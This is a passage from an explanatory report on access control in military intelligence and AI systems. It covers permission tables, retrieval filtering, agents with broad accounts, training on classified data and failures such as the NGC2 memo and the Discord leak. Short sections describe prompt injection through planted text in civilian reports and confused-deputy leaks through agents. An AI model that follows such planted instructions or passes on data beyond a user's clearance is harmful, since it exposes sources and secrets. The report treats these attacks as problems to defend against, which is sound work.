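The table grants 40 of the 252 possible permissions (nine groups × seven layers × four actions). Only two of those 40 are permissions to confirm. Checkers can confirm map entries and analysts can confirm written assessments, but no one may confirm their own work.

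Civilians can send reports but can't read anything, so an enemy who captures a civilian's phone can't see the map. Their reports don't change the map until a checker, an analyst or the AI model adds an entry based on them. These rules let civilians write to a higher security level, as Bell–LaPadula permits, without letting their reports damage trusted records.

Checkers don't see friendly positions, so, like Griselda's operators, they can't tell whether the soldiers in a report are from their own side. The system could show them only whether friendly troops are within 500 metres of a given point. A checker could still map the positions by querying one point after another, so the software should limit the number of queries and log them.

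The commander can add map entries but not confirm them. A commander who wants to attack has a motive to believe that the target is real, and if he confirmed it himself, the same person would be verifying the target and approving the attack. Some commanders will object to waiting for a junior checker. They can still act on unconfirmed information where the law allows, but the system will record that they did.

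Analysts have the most permissions, so their row needs the tightest conditions. An analyst should be able to see the identities of only the sources she runs, while other analysts see the code that replaces each name.

The ally can read only what the owner has released. Its additions should carry its name, so that users can find them later if one of its sensors turns out to be faulty. If the ally has troops in the area, it will also need to see some friendly positions, which this table doesn't allow.

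Administrators may be the most dangerous group, even though the table gives them no access to intelligence, because anyone who can change permissions can grant herself more. MITRE noted a version of this problem in Multics, the operating system it was studying, where a user who could modify a directory could obtain access to everything beneath it. A change to an administrator's own permissions should therefore require a second administrator, and the log should go to someone outside the team.

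#### The supplier and the AI model

The supplier's row contains a single letter, for the right to submit a software update for testing. That permission can affect the whole map, because a new version of the model may label thousands of objects differently. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) warn that even a beneficial update can change a model's errors or which requests it refuses, and that a supplier can withdraw its service. They propose that the state control when to upgrade and be able to return to an old version or replace the model with a competitor's.

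The design is only a proposal, and the paper omits its internal methods as trade secrets, so nobody can test it from the paper. The advice about versions is still sound, because a unit that doesn't control updates can't know whether last month's error rate still applies.

The AI model should have its own account, with the version in the account name. If it uses a checker's account, staff reading the log can't tell its proposals from a person's confirmations. If engineers find a fault in one version, staff can also use the account name to find every entry that version proposed and check them again.

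The model can add drafts to the assessments but can't read finished assessments, so that it doesn't treat its own earlier summary as fresh evidence. A person therefore has to compare today's summary with yesterday's. Wei and Shu also propose that models produce structured outputs rather than commands that other software can execute. In the invented system, the model could fill in the fields "object", "place" and "time" on a proposal form, but the form would have no field for "confirmed".

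#### One report through the table

Suppose a civilian reports a gun behind a grain store. The AI model finds a shape in drone video at the same place and proposes a map entry labelled "vehicle". A checker opens the video, sees a barrel and changes the label to "howitzer". Because this change makes an attack more likely, a second checker has to open the video and confirm the label.

The brigade commander sees the confirmed entry and decides what to do. An ally with access to that area sees the howitzer but not the civilian's name. If the civilian reports the next morning that the gun has gone, the message can't remove the entry, because the report may be false. But it should prompt a checker to look again, so that an error doesn't stay on the map.

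### Conditions and revocation

The letters in the table show the most access each group can have, and conditions reduce it. A sensor crew might be allowed to add entries only for its own sector and during its mission. An ally might be allowed to see the area of a joint operation until the operation ends. Expiry dates are particularly useful in wartime, because units move often and nobody has time to review old permissions.

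An expiry date on access can cut off a crew whose mission has run late. The software could warn the duty officer an hour before and let them extend it with one recorded action. An emergency override is also worth having, if it lasts only a few hours and someone reviews each use the next day.

To revoke a user's access, administrators have to close the account, end any open session, cancel the login key and erase data stored on the device. They can't erase copies that the user has already sent elsewhere. A phone that is offline won't receive the command to erase itself until it reconnects, so its stored data should expire automatically.

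Most revocation plans deal with what a person could read. If an enemy may have used an account, staff also need to find everything it added or confirmed since they were last sure who controlled it. They should mark those entries as unconfirmed rather than delete them, since many may be true. They should check the entries about locations near troops or possible targets first, and warn anyone who has already acted on any of them.

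### Controls in service in DELTA and Griselda

DELTA already uses many of the controls that limit who can see data. Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister, ordered its deployment across all levels of Ukraine's Defence Forces, according to the ministry's announcement, *The DELTA combat system has been deployed across all levels*. CSIS reports that different levels of command have different permissions. Andreasen's article for the Modern War Institute adds that access depends on the individual and the mission, and that public descriptions mention role-based permissions. DELTA therefore seems to base access on both roles and at least some attributes.

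In Delta Tube, DELTA's video streaming application, the owner of each stream instead chooses who can watch it, according to CSIS. This is quick, because the drone crew knows which artillery unit it is working with. But it leaves the decisions to many different owners, who may forget to remove a viewer when a unit moves on. MITRE concluded that access lists controlled by users gave only limited protection against improper changes when users came and went quickly and shared a lot of data. A wartime army fits that description, though choosing who can watch a video is less risky than choosing who can change a record.

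Andreasen writes that users log in with a hardware security key, a second factor on a phone or another approved method. A Ukrainian officer explains in NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Battlefield Innovation* (2024) that one login then opens several modules. This saves time, but anyone who steals the login can reach every module open to that user. Tiers limit the damage. The Record's *Military operations software in Ukraine was hit by Russian hackers* reports that intruders in 2022 gained only limited access to DELTA's information.

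Many Ukrainian soldiers use their own or donated phones. DELTA's developers built a device management platform that keeps military applications in an encrypted, isolated part of the phone and can erase them remotely. CSIS counted 68 applications on the platform, 14 of them built for operational needs. Using the platform was voluntary when CSIS described it, so administrators could not be sure they could erase military applications from a lost phone.

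The Record reports that the system's developers must regularly pass a polygraph test if they have access to users' personal data. It also mentions software that looks for suspicious patterns of behaviour. This software may be more useful, because polygraphs are a questionable way to detect dishonesty.

The ministry says an international company spent two months assessing DELTA, Vezha and Avengers against more than 160 security requirements and found no deviations. The announcement, *Independent assessment confirms DELTA remains compliant with all cybersecurity standards after scaling*, doesn't name the company or list the requirements. Even a system that meets every technical requirement can let too many people change the map.

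Public accounts give much less detail about who may confirm entries in DELTA. In Andreasen's example, the detector and the operator who publishes the entry are separate, but Andreasen mentions no rule requiring a second person when the operator makes the label more specific. He does say that public descriptions mention auditability, which helps staff find mistakes after they have spread.

Griselda, also in service, separates duties between organisations. Its team works mainly with military staff in intelligence, planning and civil-military cooperation. Shamrai told Lebedeva that the team deliberately neither influences nor sees the staff's decisions, because it already has access to a huge amount of information. An operator who doesn't know which targets a commander wants has less reason to favour an answer that would suit the commander.

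The military could show operators when they were wrong by returning a simple result, such as "found", "not found" or "not checked", without saying what it decided to do. Delaying the result by a few days would make it harder to infer the decision.

Griselda's developers also say that it will never hold data on Ukrainian positions, according to Militarnyi. Leaving this data out protects it better than any access permission could. However, Griselda passes its reports to DELTA, Kropyva and several other systems, each with its own users and permissions, so a warning that a report is unconfirmed helps only if it is passed on with the report.

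### A proposal for Brazil's armed forces

AI agents, programs that can plan a task, query databases and use other software by themselves, need more detailed limits than a detector does. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri et al., 2026) suggests limits for Brazil's navy, army and air force that set an agent's access and autonomy according to what people use it for.

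| Use | What the agent may access | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Non-sensitive data such as logistics, finance and maintenance | Search, combine data and write reports, with more autonomy than in other uses |
| Strategic | Consolidated intelligence and high-level planning data | Produce analyses and scenarios, while generals and the defence ministry decide |
| Operational | Command data for a theatre of operations | Combine information and propose courses of action for the commander's approval |
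| Tactical | Sensor data from a particular platform or unit, possibly in real time | Raise alerts and make suggestions, while people control any effect on weapons |

Braga and colleagues call their design conceptual and have not built a prototype. They propose testing one in a simulated exercise to measure how often people override the agent, how long approval takes and what share of recommendations have a complete trail of evidence.

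The division by use is easy to understand, and it correctly gives an agent less freedom as its output gets closer to weapons. But the administrative category is riskier than it looks. An agent that combines maintenance records could reveal how many fighter aircraft can't fly this week, even if no single record is sensitive. Its reports may therefore need a higher classification than any of the records it used.

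The main safeguard is that a person must approve any recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems. But the design also has agents keep a running summary of the situation, which can influence a commander even if it contains no recommendation. If the summary wrongly lists a village as empty, the commander may approve a later recommendation because of it. A permission table would catch this error by marking the summary as unconfirmed until someone has checked it.

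Braga and colleagues propose that agents accept instructions only from authenticated sources in the chain of command, and that data from less trusted sources be unable to alter an agent's behaviour. This resembles Biba's rule against letting less trusted data alter more trusted records. Such a rule is harder to enforce in a language model than in a database because the model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text.

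## Access limits when a language model answers questions

In the invented brigade's permission table, the AI model can read incoming reports that a drone crew can't open. If crew members can put questions to the model, they may learn what a civilian reported. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) describes language models as drawing on all the information available to them, regardless of who is allowed to see it. The software around the model therefore has to enforce the limits by controlling what text the model receives for each user.

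### From a question to an answer

The standard way to connect a model to an organisation's documents is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds documents for each question and passes them to the model. It works in five steps:

1. The software divides each document into passages and converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It stores the vector with the passage and, if the system has tiers, with the passage's layer and secrecy marking.
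3. When a user asks a question, the software converts the question into a vector as well.
4. A search finds the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's, perhaps ten of them.
5. The software sends the question and those passages to the model, which writes an answer.

These steps do not limit the search to passages the user is allowed to read. *Securing the Agent* (2026) tested a data store shared by several organisations and found that searches without a permission check leaked another organisation's data in 98–100% of probes. Ordinary questions would presumably leak data less often than deliberate probes, but a military user's question about a secret subject closely resembles a probe.

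It is safest to check the user's access during the search. If the software searches only the passages that the user may read, the model never receives the others, so it can't quote, paraphrase or hint at them.

A weaker design searches everything and removes closed passages before they reach the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the easiest method to build and "insufficient alone" for regulated data, since a single faulty filter lets the closed text through. It can also leave the model short of material. Suppose the model needs 10 passages and the software fetches 30 to allow for removals. By a formula in *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026), which studied how to hide suspect documents, the model gets too few passages when the closed share of the batch exceeds:

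1 − 1 ÷ 3 ≈ 67%

If a search returns 30 passages and 27 are closed to the user, only three remain, even if the store holds many open passages on the subject. This can happen even when the average share of closed material is low, because secret reports cluster around certain places and units.

One advantage of checking after the search is that the filter can check the master list of permissions, while a filter inside the search may use a slightly outdated copy. This matters when an administrator has just revoked a lost tablet's access. The example system in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses both filters and keeps its most restricted documents in a separate space, which seems a sensible design for a military staff too.

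Giving each role its own complete index avoids filtering, but a passage that six roles may read must then be stored six times. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) found that dividing the data works better when a user may read only a small part of it, and that one shared index with a filter is more efficient when the user may read most of it.

Filtering the finished answer is weaker than any of these methods because the model has already read the closed text, and the filter has to recognise it in new words. A filter that matches names and numbers will miss a paraphrase. *Permit* (2026) measures leaks by matching strings, so its leakage rates could also omit reworded secrets. An answer can also reveal a secret without repeating any of it. For example, if the model has read about an ambush on the northern road, advising a user to take the southern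 road leaks that information.

Asking the model to enforce the rules itself is no better. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) cites the OrgAccess benchmark, on which even GPT-4.1 struggled to follow several interacting access rules. Newer models may well do better, but a database that returns only permitted passages doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

### The same question from two people

At 23:00, a member of a sensor crew asks the brigade's model, "Is the gun behind the grain store still there?" A senior analyst asks the same question. The system holds five relevant passages.

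| Passage | Crew member may read | Analyst may read | Model may read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map entry: howitzer behind the store, confirmed at 14:30 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Video note: barrel visible at 14:10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian's message: the gun leaves at about 22:00 each night | No | Yes | Yes |
| The civilian's name | No | Yes | No |
| Order: a supply column will pass the store at 23:30 | Yes | Yes | No |

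The software should use a passage only if both the person and the model may read it. The crew member's answer is therefore based on the map entry and the video: a howitzer was there at 14:10, a checker confirmed it at 14:30, and the search found nothing later. The analyst's answer adds that, according to one unchecked message, the howitzer leaves at about 22:00 each night. Neither answer includes the civilian's name or the supply column, although the analyst can look up both elsewhere in the system.

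The crew's answer is accurate but much less useful, and the crew may send a drone to an empty yard. Someone with access to the message can solve this by adding "may move at night" to the map. That person has to judge whether the note would expose the civilian, since perhaps only two households can see the yard after dark.

*Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) lists three responses to a question that the user is only partly entitled to ask. The system can refuse, answer the permitted part and explain the limit, or ask the user to narrow the question. An explanation such as "One report withheld" would reveal to the crew that someone near the grain store is talking to the army. A fixed notice on every answer, such as "This answer covers only the layers open to you", would not reveal this, because it appears whether or not the software has left anything out.

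Lists of suggestions can leak information in the same way. If a crew member asks about "Sparrow" and the software offers a choice between a drone and a secret operation of that name, it has disclosed the operation before answering. *Beyond Document Retrieval* recommends checking permissions before the software shows such a list. Saved answers can also leak information, so if the software stores the analyst's answer to save time, it mustn't reuse that answer for the crew.

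### Measured leakage

In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) put the permission rule inside the database. In tests on 50,000 documents, they eliminated leaks between organisations. Searches limited to one organisation's documents also took 74% less time than in a conventional system, so the protection need not slow users down.

*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of this research, reports that the leak rate fell from 0.2% to zero across 1,000 queries. At 10,000 questions a day, a rate of 0.2% would mean 20 leaks a day. Finding no leaks in 1,000 queries doesn't by itself rule out a true rate of up to about 0.3%. The design is a better reason for confidence, because the database applies the same rule however a user words the question.

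The database enforces a passage's label even when the label is wrong. If a clerk marks an informant's report as open, every crew can retrieve it. *Protection Is Not One Event* reports that some retrieval defences remain vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the labels are wrong.

Filters based on meaning rather than labels could catch some of these mistakes, but they make many of their own. *ARBITER* (2025) added AI checks to role-based control and reached 85% accuracy on synthetic roles, which its developers considered too low for deployment. In another system covered by the survey, a confidentiality filter's recall fell to 74.35% when users left the project's name out of their questions, which people often do without trying to get around a filter.

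A system can also have a low leakage rate because it fails to find the protected information. *MemArena* (2026) tested personal assistants that were supposed to keep their owners' protected facts from other people, and found that the assistants mostly withheld a fact because they didn't have it. With one keyword search, the relevant record fell outside the top ten results for 76.7% of 73 protected questions. A better search engine would have made that system leak more. Anyone testing a military system should therefore ask each question twice, first as a user who is allowed to see the answer and then as one who isn't. Refusing the second user is evidence of working access limits only if the first user gets the answer.

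### Agents with more access than the person asking

An AI agent often has its own account, which usually needs broad permissions because the agent works for many people. If the software checks only the agent's permissions, a crew member can ask it to summarise everything about the grain store and receive the civilian's message after all. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem.

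The remedy is to apply the rule from the worked question at each step, so that the agent may do only what both it and the person it is working for are allowed to do. *Securing the Agent* places this check on the server that runs the agent, where the model can't skip it. If one agent hands part of a task to another, it has to pass on the original person's identity. Otherwise the second agent will apply the first agent's permissions instead of the person's. A scheduled job, such as a nightly summary, runs without anyone asking for it, so it needs a named owner and a fixed list of recipients.

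Agents also make planted instructions more dangerous. An adversary can put text into a document, hoping a model will treat it as a command. Permission filters don't remove the document if the user is allowed to read it. In the brigade, anyone who can send a civilian report can get text to the model, and that text would do the most damage in the session of the analyst with the widest access.

Engineers can't yet rely on models to ignore every planted instruction, so they should limit what an agent could do if it follows one. For example, an agent that reads incoming reports could have no access to source identities and no ability to send messages. Sending anything to another unit could require a click from a person who can see the full text and the recipient.

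Some of these limits annoy users. In September, an American official complained about being unable to build agents in GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work, or connect it to an inbox (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But blocking inbox access also removes an easy route for planted instructions, since an inbox contains text from strangers. The limits may not last, because the portal's task force was already training sailors to build agents in July.

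### Information learned in training

With retrieval, documents stay outside the model, and software can allow or block access to each one. Training instead adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, and each document may change many of them slightly. After training, the model contains no labelled passage that a filter could remove. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such knowledge as spread across the network and entangled with general abilities, so that engineers can't cleanly separate it without making the model worse.

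Leaving a document out of the training data may not stop a model from reproducing its contents either. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) found that models could still complete some passages word for word after researchers had filtered out exact copies. Several of these passages came from web pages that repeated their own titles, so a model could complete them by following the pattern. Military reports also follow templates and repeat one another, so removing one secret report could leave much of its content in summaries other staffs wrote from it.

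One workaround is to train a separate adapter, a small set of additional weights, for each access level and to load only those that the user is entitled to. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) describes AdapterSwap, a system that does this. The method works for a few broad levels but poorly for need-to-know restrictions, because an adapter trained on all secret reports exposes all of them to anyone allowed to load it. The simplest safe rule is to treat the whole model as being as secret as the most secret material in its training data, and to restrict it to people who may see all of that data.

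#### The Pentagon's plan

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon planned to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. At the time, the models could read classified documents to answer questions but could not learn from them, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. Training would take place in accredited data centres. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need a clearance to see it, which would happen only rarely. Officials planned to test the training first on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

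These safeguards deal mainly with leaks to outsiders. Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that if the whole Defense Department used the same model, people could get information from it that they weren't cleared to see, according to Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data*. The research on entangled knowledge supports his concern. Keeping the model in a secure building protects its weights from theft, but doesn't prevent a logistics clerk from getting restricted information by asking it a question.

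A model trained on past operations might give more accurate and detailed answers about similar ones. In The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?*, Emily Harding of CSIS describes a Catch-22 in which too much data creates security risks and too little makes the tools less effective. Retrieval avoids part of this problem because analysts can use secret documents without the model storing them.

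The steps announced since March concern running models on classified networks. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* mentions May agreements with eight companies to deploy AI there. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks* reports that on 27 October Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, ordered a study of commercial AI and cloud services on those networks, including how suppliers could get access to customers' data. None of these announcements reports that training on classified data has begun.

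Retrieval also makes it easier to change models, which became a practical concern when the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. According to Vincent, Michael told reporters in September that about 90% of classified work had moved from Anthropic's models to those of other companies and that Maven had switched months earlier. A staff that uses retrieval can keep its documents and permissions when it changes models. If it had trained the old model on secret reports, it would have to train the new one on them too and decide what to do with the old weights.

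### Harmless items that become secret together

Even perfect filtering doesn't determine who may see an answer, because facts can become secret when combined, like the aircraft maintenance records in the Brazilian proposal. This is called classification by compilation. The Mack Institute at the Wharton School gives the example of a satellite image of a field, which may not need protection by itself but may be highly classified when combined with its date, time and location and details of the satellite's orbit.

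Summaries are particularly likely to cause this problem because they are meant to bring scattered facts together. Suppose three open records show that a fuel depot has doubled its deliveries, a hospital has cancelled leave and engineers have strengthened a bridge. The permission filter would approve every passage, but a model asked "What has changed in the district this week?" could put all three facts in one paragraph, and a reader would see preparations for an attack.

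Nobody can mark every combination of passages in advance, since 1,000 passages contain 499,500 pairs even before counting larger groups, so someone has to judge the answer after the model has written it. A user can also collect the pieces of a sensitive combination through separate questions, each with a harmless answer. The system should therefore record what each user has asked about sensitive subjects, though it will be hard to distinguish a spy from a diligent analyst.

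### Marking an answer drawn from several layers

A generated answer needs a marking before anyone can share it, and there are several ways to choose one.

| Method | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Use the highest marking of any retrieved passage | Software can apply it without judging the content | The marking is often too high, because the secret passage may have added nothing |
| Use the highest marking of any cited passage | Fewer answers get a high marking | A secret passage can influence the wording without a citation |
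| Mark each sentence separately | Readers can see which parts they may share | Every sentence needs a correct link to its sources |
| Write a new answer using only passages the recipients may read | No closed passage reaches the new answer | The new answer is less complete |
| Let a trained person decide | A person may notice a revealing combination | It is slow |

If every answer takes the highest marking among the passages it draws on, most long answers will be secret. Suppose that 5% of the passages in a store are secret and that the software draws each passage independently.

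Answers from 10 passages: 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% marked secret

Answers from 20 passages: 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% marked secret

A drone crew can't receive those answers, even when everything useful in them came from open video. The Mack Institute warns that overclassification also slows the foreign disclosure offices that approve sharing with allies. But the highest marking can also be too low, because the answer about the fuel depot, the hospital and the bridge would be marked unclassified.

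An answer can carry the highest marking while it stays on the analyst's screen, and the system can generate a new answer when she wants to send it to a lower tier. Deleting the secret sentences from the old answer is less safe, because the model may have used secret passages to write the rest. A person should check the new version for details that are revealing in combination before it leaves the unit.

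### The Pentagon's classification pilot

Permission filters and answer markings depend on someone having classified the original documents correctly. On 5 October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot that will do part of this work with the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools developed by the Air Force. A small deployment is due within 180 days, ExecutiveGov reports.

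If the pilot succeeds, ACME will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions. These decisions establish for the first time that information needs protection, and specially designated officials have historically made them, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). "Reference" could mean a catalogue of officials' decisions that software helps to write and search, or a system that makes the decisions itself.

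The memo makes the Air Force secretary responsible for running the pilot and the under secretary for intelligence and security responsible for overseeing it. The published passages describe this supervision of the programme but don't establish whether an official must confirm each marking. The Pentagon was clearer about this in a 2018 request. The Register's *I see you're trying to leak a file!* (2018) reports that the department asked suppliers for a tool that could suggest markings but would leave the final choice to the user.

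The case for automation is strong. An Air Force notice in August described outdated programs used by hundreds of officials, high error rates, frequent overclassification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. At one minute a page, a person working 1,800 hours a year would need about 1,300 years to read that backlog. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce misclassification and that most information is probably not sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much. He also warned that a system could misclassify information faster than people do, and that an adversary could piece together secrets from separately declassified items.

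Correct markings are hard to establish, so researchers often use leaked American diplomatic cables, which officials had already classified. *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) draws on a collection of 251,287 cables with seven markings. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) describes how researchers removed phrases such as "this cable is classified SECRET" so that the software couldn't read the answer in the text. But a classifier that learns to match officials' decisions will also learn their habit of overclassifying, one of the problems Feinberg wants to solve. Marking cables one at a time also doesn't test whether software can recognise a secret combination.

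The Mack Institute argues that a person will always be necessary in classification, but people can't carefully read all 140 million pages in the backlog. Marking a document too low is the worse mistake, because an official can later lower a marking that is too high, but nobody can recall a secret once an adversary has read it. People should therefore check every proposal to lower a marking or release a document, and a random sample of the rest. If even 1% of the backlog were marked too low, 1.4 million pages would be open to people who shouldn't see them, and a retrieval system would return those pages to anyone who asked the right question.

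## How access limits fail

Access limits fail when they let in people who don't need the information or keep out people who do. Failures from loose limits are better documented because they can lead to leaks and investigations. Limits that are too tight usually cause delays or leave wrong entries uncorrected.

### The memo on the US Army's prototype

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the US Army's programme for connecting soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders through shared data. In 2025 the Army gave the defence company Anduril a $100 million contract for a prototype, with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms as partners. Anduril said it had a version working in a field test eight weeks later.

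On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, signed an internal memo about its security. "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing", he wrote, according to the Reuters report in BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*. He added that the Army couldn't verify that the software was secure.

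Anyone with an NGC2 account could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or job. In the invented brigade, that would let a drone crew read the informants' names. dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2* lists role-based access control as the missing safeguard. The system also kept no log of what users did, so a person could misuse classified information without leaving a trace.

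The platform hosted third-party applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 serious flaws in its code. Three others each had over 200 possible flaws that reviewers still had to examine. An unassessed application is also an access problem, because an intruder who takes control of it may get any data the application can access.

Chiulli concluded that an adversary could gain lasting access without anyone noticing, and that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk". Pomerleau reports in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that Chiulli also criticised "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight.

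The memo described an early prototype. In the first exercise in the series, ten days later, one observer directed one gun, so probably few people could have misused the access. But permissions are easier to fix at that stage than after thousands of soldiers have come to rely on seeing everything.

### The replies and the fixes

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025) reports that the Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said the review had helped the programme office and the supplier sort the vulnerabilities by urgency and mitigate them.

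Garciga later said that many problems had taken only days or weeks to fix and that he thought one application still had vulnerabilities (Stone, 2025, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*). Army officials also said the fixes had allowed the September exercise to start on time, dev.ua reports.

These replies address faulty code better than they address access. Palantir's statement could be true and still not answer Chiulli's main complaint, because software with no coding flaws can still show every document to every user. Garciga's remark about the one remaining application has the same limitation. Anduril responded to all the concerns but didn't explain what it changed.

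In October 2025, Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who oversees the Army's networks, still described attribute-based access control as an Army goal. He also asked how the Army should tag and label data to protect it, according to GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*. The Army may have introduced basic access roles by then, but software can't restrict access to individual items until someone has labelled them.

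The evidence of progress on software reviews is stronger. In the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025), a transcript of a November press briefing, programme lead Joseph Welch said that approving a new application took days instead of nearly a year. By the summer of 2026 the platform had more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports Welch as saying that each application went through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before use.

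Axios also reports that monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application during recent testing and isolated it automatically. The Army can therefore see at least some of what its software is doing, which is an improvement on the situation in the memo. This doesn't establish whether the system also records what each person reads and changes.

In October 2026, Chiulli, by then the Army's acting chief information officer, helped launch a service that automatically scans suppliers' code. MeriTalk's *Army Launches Project Gatekeeper to Speed Commercial Software Cyber Reviews* reports the Army's claim that the service cuts evaluations from months to minutes. Faster reviews leave people with less excuse to skip them. But even after a clean scan, a person still has to decide how much data the application should be able to read.

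### One data layer for more units

In June 2026 the Army chose a single common data layer, which supplies data to all the system's applications. Anduril leads the work with its Lattice software, Palantir supplies its Foundry platform, and Raft provides registries and tools for translating data, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026).

Lockheed Martin had built a parallel prototype for the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii. It still leads the work there but now must use Anduril's data layer. An Anduril manager expected to finish installing the data layer in that division by the end of the year, according to DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline*.

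A common layer should let administrators correct a bad permission rule once instead of in several systems, but one bad rule can also expose data from every unit that uses the layer. The potential harm will grow with the expansion to I Corps, a headquarters for the Pacific that commands four divisions and works with allied forces. Anduril's contract for this expansion is worth up to $1.8 billion over five years (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*).

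Senior leaders called a large desert test in July a success, although the hardware overheated. The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps with the system by the end of fiscal year 2032. Congress's auditors found that the Army had neither a schedule showing which units would get it in which year nor an estimate of the full cost (GAO, *Army Modernization*, 2026). In October the commander of I Corps said that the timing depended on resources (Ceder, *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*, 2026).

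### When nobody can tell who changed a record

Missing logs prevent a checker from judging an entry, and also make spies harder to catch, which is the problem people usually discuss. Suppose the map shows a clinic at 09:00 and an ammunition store in the same building at 11:00. A checker may have changed the label after seeing new evidence, someone may have clicked the wrong building, a new version of the model may have relabelled it, or an intruder may have altered the entry. Without a record of the change, a checker looking at the screen cannot tell which of these happened.

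With a log, the next checker can find the account that made the change, ask its owner why, and see whether that person opened an image first. She can also see what else the account changed. An application may keep its own history, but that helps little if the history doesn't identify the person or if the entry has passed through a second application.

The clean-up also becomes much larger. Suppose someone used a captured tablet's account to change 40 of the 5,000 entries on a map, and each entry takes five minutes to check.

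With a log: 40 × 5 minutes ≈ 3 hours

Without a log: 5,000 × 5 minutes ≈ 417 hours

Few units could spare 417 hours, so most would have to either keep using a map they had reason to distrust or discard thousands of correct entries along with the 40 doubtful ones.

Accurate logs depend on logins that soldiers can use in the field. Major General Patrick Ellis told Axios that an earlier version of NGC2's tablet software made troops repeatedly type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. This gives a crew a strong reason to share one open session, and the log then records everyone's actions under the name of whoever logged in first. Commanders got the suppliers to change the design so that a soldier logs in once while other controls run in the background. This probably made the log more accurate and the tablets easier to use.

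### The phishing of DELTA users

In December 2022, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, warned of messages telling DELTA users to update their security certificates. They came through messaging apps and from a defence ministry employee's hijacked email account. The messages led to malicious software that collected files and browser data, which can include saved passwords.

Permission rules can work perfectly and still admit an intruder who has a soldier's login. The intruder gets the soldier's access tier, and any false entry they make appears under the soldier's name, so other users will trust it more than an anonymous message. The log correctly records which account was used, but investigators may start by questioning the innocent soldier.

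The protection of the ministry mailbox clearly failed, since the attackers sent messages from a real address. In its warning, CERT-UA did not establish whether the targeted users also lacked a second login factor. Users could have protected themselves by confirming the request through another channel before installing anything.

DELTA's hardware keys and second login factors now make a stolen password much less useful. Its phone platform also limits what malicious software elsewhere on the phone can collect from soldiers who use it. Neither measure is known to be a direct response to the phishing.

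DELTA has also had regular outside assessments. According to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, one in July 2024 found that the system met the established standards, and the later check against more than 160 requirements found that it had stayed secure as it grew. These results are reassuring about the technology, although the ministry that reported them also runs DELTA. They are weaker evidence about phishing, because a user of a secure system can still open a convincing attachment.

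### The Discord leak

Jack Teixeira, a junior airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit. He held a top secret clearance because he worked on a network that carried top secret material. He used his own account to read intelligence unrelated to his work, including reports on the war in Ukraine, and shared it with friends on the chat platform Discord. The documents spread across the internet in April 2023, and the FBI arrested him that month. A court sentenced him to 15 years in prison in November 2024.

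The unit failed to apply the need-to-know safeguard. A technician can usually keep the network running without reading the reports that pass through it. The Air Force inspector general's investigation, published in December 2023, found that the unit had encouraged support staff to attend intelligence briefings so they would understand the purpose of their work. This gave them more classified detail than they needed and made it harder for colleagues to question anyone's interest in it.

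Supervisors noticed Teixeira's behaviour and told him to stop, but some who knew about it did not report it fully. A software rule that let his account manage the servers without opening the documents on them would have been more dependable, because nobody would have had to decide whether a young colleague was dangerous or just curious.

The leak also made the documents harder to verify. Someone altered a copy of one document to lower its count of Russian dead, and both versions circulated online. A photograph of a printed page comes with no record of the page's origin or changes, so readers had to compare copies to work out which version was genuine.

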